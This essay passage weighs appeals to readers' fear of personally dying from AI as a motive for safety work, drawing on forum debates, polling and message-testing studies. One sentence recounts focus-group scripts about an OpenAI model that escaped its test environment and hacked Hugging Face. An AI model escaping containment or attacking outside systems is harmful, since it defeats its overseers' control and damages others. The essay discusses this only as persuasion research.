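Other supporters see AGI as humanity's best way to escape the dangers of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This justifies hurrying only if those dangers are large compared with the safety people could gain by waiting. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, nuclear war and pandemics together have about a 0.2% chance of killing an American over five years. A critic of acceleration on the forum guessed that the risk of nuclear war and similar disasters was closer to 1% a year. Even at that rate, and even if every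 such disaster were fatal, the young adult in the five-year example would have an 85% chance of surviving if people waited and 80% if they launched AGI now.

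## Fear for one's own life as a motive for safety work

Suppose a law student reads that AI may kill her before she turns 50, and she gives up her degree to work on AI safety. Her fear motivated the choice but, on the earlier figures, doesn't justify it, because the career would probably lower her own risk of death by a few dozen micromorts at most. Fear might also affect how well she does the work, either by making her more determined or by stopping her from thinking clearly.

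### You and everyone you know

Two essays from early 2022 urged people to argue from the danger to people alive today. In February, Nanda (2022) wrote in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* that a chance of at least 1% that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, or at least 0.1% that biological threats do, is enough to support most of what effective altruists want people to do. He wanted introductory talks to leave out most of the moral philosophy, because each extra claim gives listeners another chance to disagree. Nanda doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, but he works on AI safety full time.

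Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the same case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, in what he called a deliberately inflammatory way. He told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought this would get people's attention much better than asking them to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000.

This approach avoids arguments about whether future people matter. It also avoids arguments about whether to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, since a 1% risk isn't tiny. Nanda pointed out that people expect bridges and planes to have a much lower risk of disaster than 0.1%. But one person's effect on the risk is still tiny, because one career might avert only 12 or 49 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

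In both essays, nearly all of the justification comes from the value of other people's lives, although the word "you" may catch the reader's attention. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. For someone who counts only their own life, the same chance is worth about $10.

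Even for an altruist, the size of a danger isn't enough to justify the work. A commenter on Nanda's essay said that people also need a good plan for reducing the danger, and that many people in the field think careless work could increase it.

The 2022 post about dying young added a number to this appeal, and it moved at least one reader. This reader had known about the risk from AI for a while, but said it hadn't hit them emotionally that they could die too, and not just "humanity" in the abstract. That is one report, from someone who already took the risk seriously. It doesn't show whether the post would persuade a newcomer, or whether the reader did anything differently afterwards.

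Self-preservation was not the author's main motive. He said the figures appealed to his concern for duty and character, because they made the work feel like a response to a real danger to most people alive today.

### Soldiers, philosophers and generals

Another reader felt queasy about telling people in detail that they might die, even if it was true. The reader worried that this would make people less playful and imaginative, and lead them to make worse decisions about research and careers than if they calmly asked how to do the most good.

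The author had the opposite intuition. He thought the bigger problem was that AI safety seemed weird and speculative, which put it at a disadvantage against causes with more visible victims. This is a good reason to expect the appeal to self-interest to attract people to safety work, but it doesn't address the worry about how they will think once they join.

The reader then described three kinds of people that AI safety might need:

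- Soldiers carry out a plan when everyone already knows what the problem is. They need grit.
- Philosophers explore problems that nobody understands well yet. They need to be creative.
- Generals have a clear goal but must weigh risks, morale and logistics to reach it.

The reader thought a vivid sense of the danger could help soldiers and perhaps generals, but not philosophers. Dwelling on one's own death seemed bad for all three. A general obsessed with being killed will probably make more mistakes, because they aren't trying as hard to win.

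If this is right, the effect of fear depends on the job. Fear might do little harm to someone running a standard safety test on a new model, and much more to someone trying to invent a way to tell whether a model is lying. The reader thought the problems in AI safety were still too poorly defined for people to think of themselves as generals in a war, which suggests that creative work matters a lot.

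The reader admitted that all of this was speculation. They suggested looking at whether people who research ageing, cancer or heart disease are motivated or depressed by the thought that their failures may one day contribute to their own deaths. Nobody in the discussion had an answer.

### Mental health

One commenter worried more that some young effective altruists would die by suicide or through risky activities in the next ten years than that an existential catastrophe would kill them. The commenter suspected that focusing on death from such a catastrophe was linked to poor mental health, but called this "an intuition, nothing more". Even if the two are linked, poor mental health could cause the focus on catastrophe, because anxious people may pay more attention to frightening forecasts.

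The author replied that this had been his biggest hesitation about publishing the post, and that he was open to the argument that it had done more harm than good. He tried to reassure readers that a 3.7% risk isn't that high. Someone answered that they would never have thought they had a roughly 5% chance of dying in the next 30 years even without AI, and that this frightened them.

A psychology professor who commented on Alexander's essay agreed that talk of extinction gets newcomers' attention. But he thought that people who already understand the danger risk burnout and fatalism, and need hopeful visions of the future to keep going.

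### People who join for the wrong reasons

Another objection to the 2022 post was that it might attract people with the wrong values. A commenter who cared about future people and animals argued that if safety researchers cared only about humans alive today, the AI systems they helped build might end up with the same narrow values.

The author was unconvinced, because he saw AI safety as the problem of making AGI that doesn't kill everyone and didn't expect researchers to give it a complete set of values. If someone did have to choose those values, he thought many groups would be involved and effective altruists were unlikely to make the final decision. The commenter replied that they could still have a large influence, which might matter more than the lives of everyone now alive because the future could be so large. That reply will persuade longtermists but not a selfish person.

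The philosopher William MacAskill raised a more practical problem in his reply to Alexander. He prefers to promote goals rather than means, because people who share a goal will change their methods when the facts change. People who eat less meat for their health, by contrast, might switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help animals.

MacAskill listed several ways recruiting people through fear of extinction could go wrong. If progress in AI slowed and the danger no longer seemed close, these recruits might leave for something else. They might also ignore outcomes in which AI kills nobody but permanently locks in bad values. Some might decide that the chance of a blissful, endless life was worth the risk, and try to speed AI up.

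All three would be reasonable choices for someone who joined only to save their own life. An old or ill person who expects AGI to cure ageing can have a selfish reason to hurry its development, even if the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Alexander is right that longtermists and people who care about everyone alive today would usually support the same work, but people who care only about themselves are less likely to support it.

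### Keeping ordinary plans

One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the risk from AI shouldn't change most people's life plans, and that "we're all doomed" is a contagious mood. Its author, who works indirectly on defending against AI risks, started from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI this century and divided it by five because the world is so hard to predict.

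The resulting 2% is close to other risks that people live with. The essay put the lifetime risk of death at about 1% from a car crash, 1.5% from an opioid overdose and 14% from cancer. It advised wearing a seatbelt, being nice to AI safety researchers and putting a little money in a pension. Someone deciding whether to have a child might worry a little about AI, but few people would decide against having one because the child might one day overdose.

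Dividing by five is hard to justify. Surprises can create dangers as well as remove them, and the essay's list of possible surprises included a nuclear war that kills most people. A reader also said the title had led them to expect an argument that would hold even if the risk was high.

Part of the advice holds even if the risk is higher. On the high estimate in the earlier table, a 23-year-old man has a 35% chance of being killed by AI within 30 years. He would still have a better than 60% chance of reaching 53, so he would be unwise to spend his pension now. But he might reasonably save somewhat less, or take a trip he had planned for his retirement sooner.

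### What AI messages do to people's beliefs

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people are more likely to act on AI risk when told that AI might kill them personally than when given a different message. The nearest studies are about human extinction in general, and most measure beliefs rather than actions.

The largest study is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce worry about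 immediate harms such as bias and job losses, and participants still worried more about those harms than about existential threats.

A quarter of a point is a modest change, but it came from only five headlines. Longer written arguments may not have much more effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that in its main round, arguments moved people's views up only slightly more often than down.

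The Harvard event had a larger effect on newcomers than on experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared 89 people's answers before and after a talk and discussion lasting about an hour. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

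The share of attendees who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. However, the event had no control group, one of the paper's two authors gave the talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Agreeing with a statement is also much easier than changing careers.

People who believe AI is dangerous don't necessarily make it a priority. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a report on polling of about 10,000 people in five countries, notes that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

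### What makes people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. In October 2025, each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions by picking the strongest and weakest of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who have the most years to lose.

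This counts against campaigns about extinction, but it is weaker evidence against the personal appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their existential messages as being about diffuse or long-term threats, which the 2022 post was trying to avoid. The method also measures only how strong each message is compared with the others, so a message can come last and still persuade people.

They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, and that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore make them defensive. If so, making the message more personal would make them more defensive. But they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI.

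Some of their results suggest that people weren't thinking mainly of themselves. The messages about jobs and children appealed most to people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom presumably no longer have a job to lose. People without children ranked messages about children second. Similarly, MacAskill described earlier tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which two of the three most popular messages were about children or grandchildren and none of the three mentioned the reader's own death.

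Later tests by Rethink Priorities partly support Nanda and Alexander. People consistently liked the term "longtermism" less than the alternatives, and liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well. This is a reason to drop the longtermist label, but it doesn't show that appealing to fear is the best replacement.

A real incident may persuade people more than either philosophy or fear. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious describes focus groups it ran in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The first script quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals but not conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.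 Many participants were horrified and no longer found catastrophe far-fetched.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits the argument of a commenter on the 2022 post, who said people needed a very specific picture of how AI could kill everyone and compared this to the research on nuclear winter in the early 1980s. A personal probability of 3.7% is specific about how likely someone is to die, but not about how it would happen.

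Participants in the focus groups also didn't believe many of the claims that AI would hugely improve health and longevity. The hope of living for centuries is therefore unlikely to make most voters want to speed AI up, as MacAskill worries some people do, though it may appeal more to the people who build AI.

### Fear with nothing to do

Research on health campaigns helps explain when fear leads to action. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises two theories of how people respond to frightening messages. In both, people judge how serious and likely a threat is, and whether they can do anything about it. People who feel threatened are more likely to protect themselves if they feel able to act, but may deny or avoid the message if they feel helpless.

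According to the same summary, reviews of many experiments have found that strong fear appeals with clear solutions change attitudes and behaviour more than weak ones do. Too much fear without a way to cope can have the opposite effect.

Appealing to people's fear of dying from AI has a serious weakness, because someone who works on safety can lower their own risk only very slightly. A smoker who fears lung cancer, by contrast, can lower their risk a lot by quitting. The more accurately a campaign describes how little one person can do, the more helpless a selfish listener should feel. One online writer joked that nobody will be inspired to hear that their vote reduces the chance of extinction as much as four minutes of safety research.

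A campaign can instead tell people what they could achieve together. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) describes theories in which people act when they share a grievance, identify with a group and believe a joint effort can work. Distress can then motivate people, but it can make them withdraw if the effort seems futile.

There is some sign of this with AI. In one experiment, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, fearful messages raised people's estimates of the risk the most and most clearly increased support for a six-month pause in AI development. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made people think regulation would work. Both kinds of message made people more likely to look for information and discuss the risk with others.

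However, a selfish person who believes the group can succeed will still prefer to free ride. If such messages make people act, it is probably because they care about the group or want to do their part.

Strong feelings also don't always lead to action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report about climate change, a letter from someone living in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity. The letter from their own child did no better than the one from a stranger.

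The trial didn't include an appeal to the parents' own survival, so it can't show whether selfish or altruistic messages work better. Still, it gives us reason not to judge the 2022 post by how strongly its readers felt.

### Why safety researchers do the work

There doesn't seem to be a good survey asking safety researchers why they chose the field and whether they feared for their own lives, which would be the most useful evidence. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists generally considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. A critic with larger samples replied that AI risk was only slightly behind global poverty, and that the most committed people favoured longtermist causes. That hints at altruistic motives, but people's views on which cause is best don't show what motivates them.

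Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act. They suspect that such people are unusual in being able to think about death and keep working. If they are right, appeals to this fear that work inside the field could fail outside it.

Nanda, by contrast, says the arguments can be depressing, and that someone may accept them without feeling able to spend their life reducing unlikely disasters. He finds it easier to get motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around people who value the work, which makes it feel exciting and high-status.

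These motives are partly selfish too, and they are more dependable than fear of death. An interesting job and the respect of friends benefit the worker every week, whether or not the research changes anything. The added safety is worth perhaps $120 to the worker over a whole career.

### What a frightened, selfish person would do

Once people see how little their own safety work protects them, fear for their lives should mostly lead them to low-effort political support and private precautions.

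Political support for AI safety measures is already common. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That figure may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and made respondents choose between two approaches. The poll also doesn't show that respondents feared for their lives. Participants in the Engagious focus groups supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and the Existential Risk Observatory has found that some people who are unaware of the extinction risk often support far-reaching measures such as a pause.

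A selfish person may have reason to do slightly more than answer a poll. Suppose a law would halve a 4.5% risk of death. For someone with fifty years left, signing a petition for one minute is worthwhile if the signature has a better than 1 in 600,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes. A full day at a protest takes 1,440 times as long, so it would require about a 1 in 400 chance. Fear could therefore lead many selfish people to sign petitions but few to organise.

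People usually respond to a personal threat by taking private precautions. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining can protect an individual worker, but hardly anything can protect one person from an AI that kills everyone. A frightened person would therefore improve their chances of survival more by exercising than by taking private precautions against AI.

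They should also protect their mental health. A commenter on the 2022 post put the yearly risk of suicide for college-aged Americans at about 1 in 6,000, or 167 micromorts. If dread about AI raised that risk by a tenth for one year, it would add 17 micromorts, which is more than the 12 that a career in a safety field of 1,400 people might remove.

The former law student, who joined the field out of fear, has little selfish reason to stay if an AI company offers her better pay.
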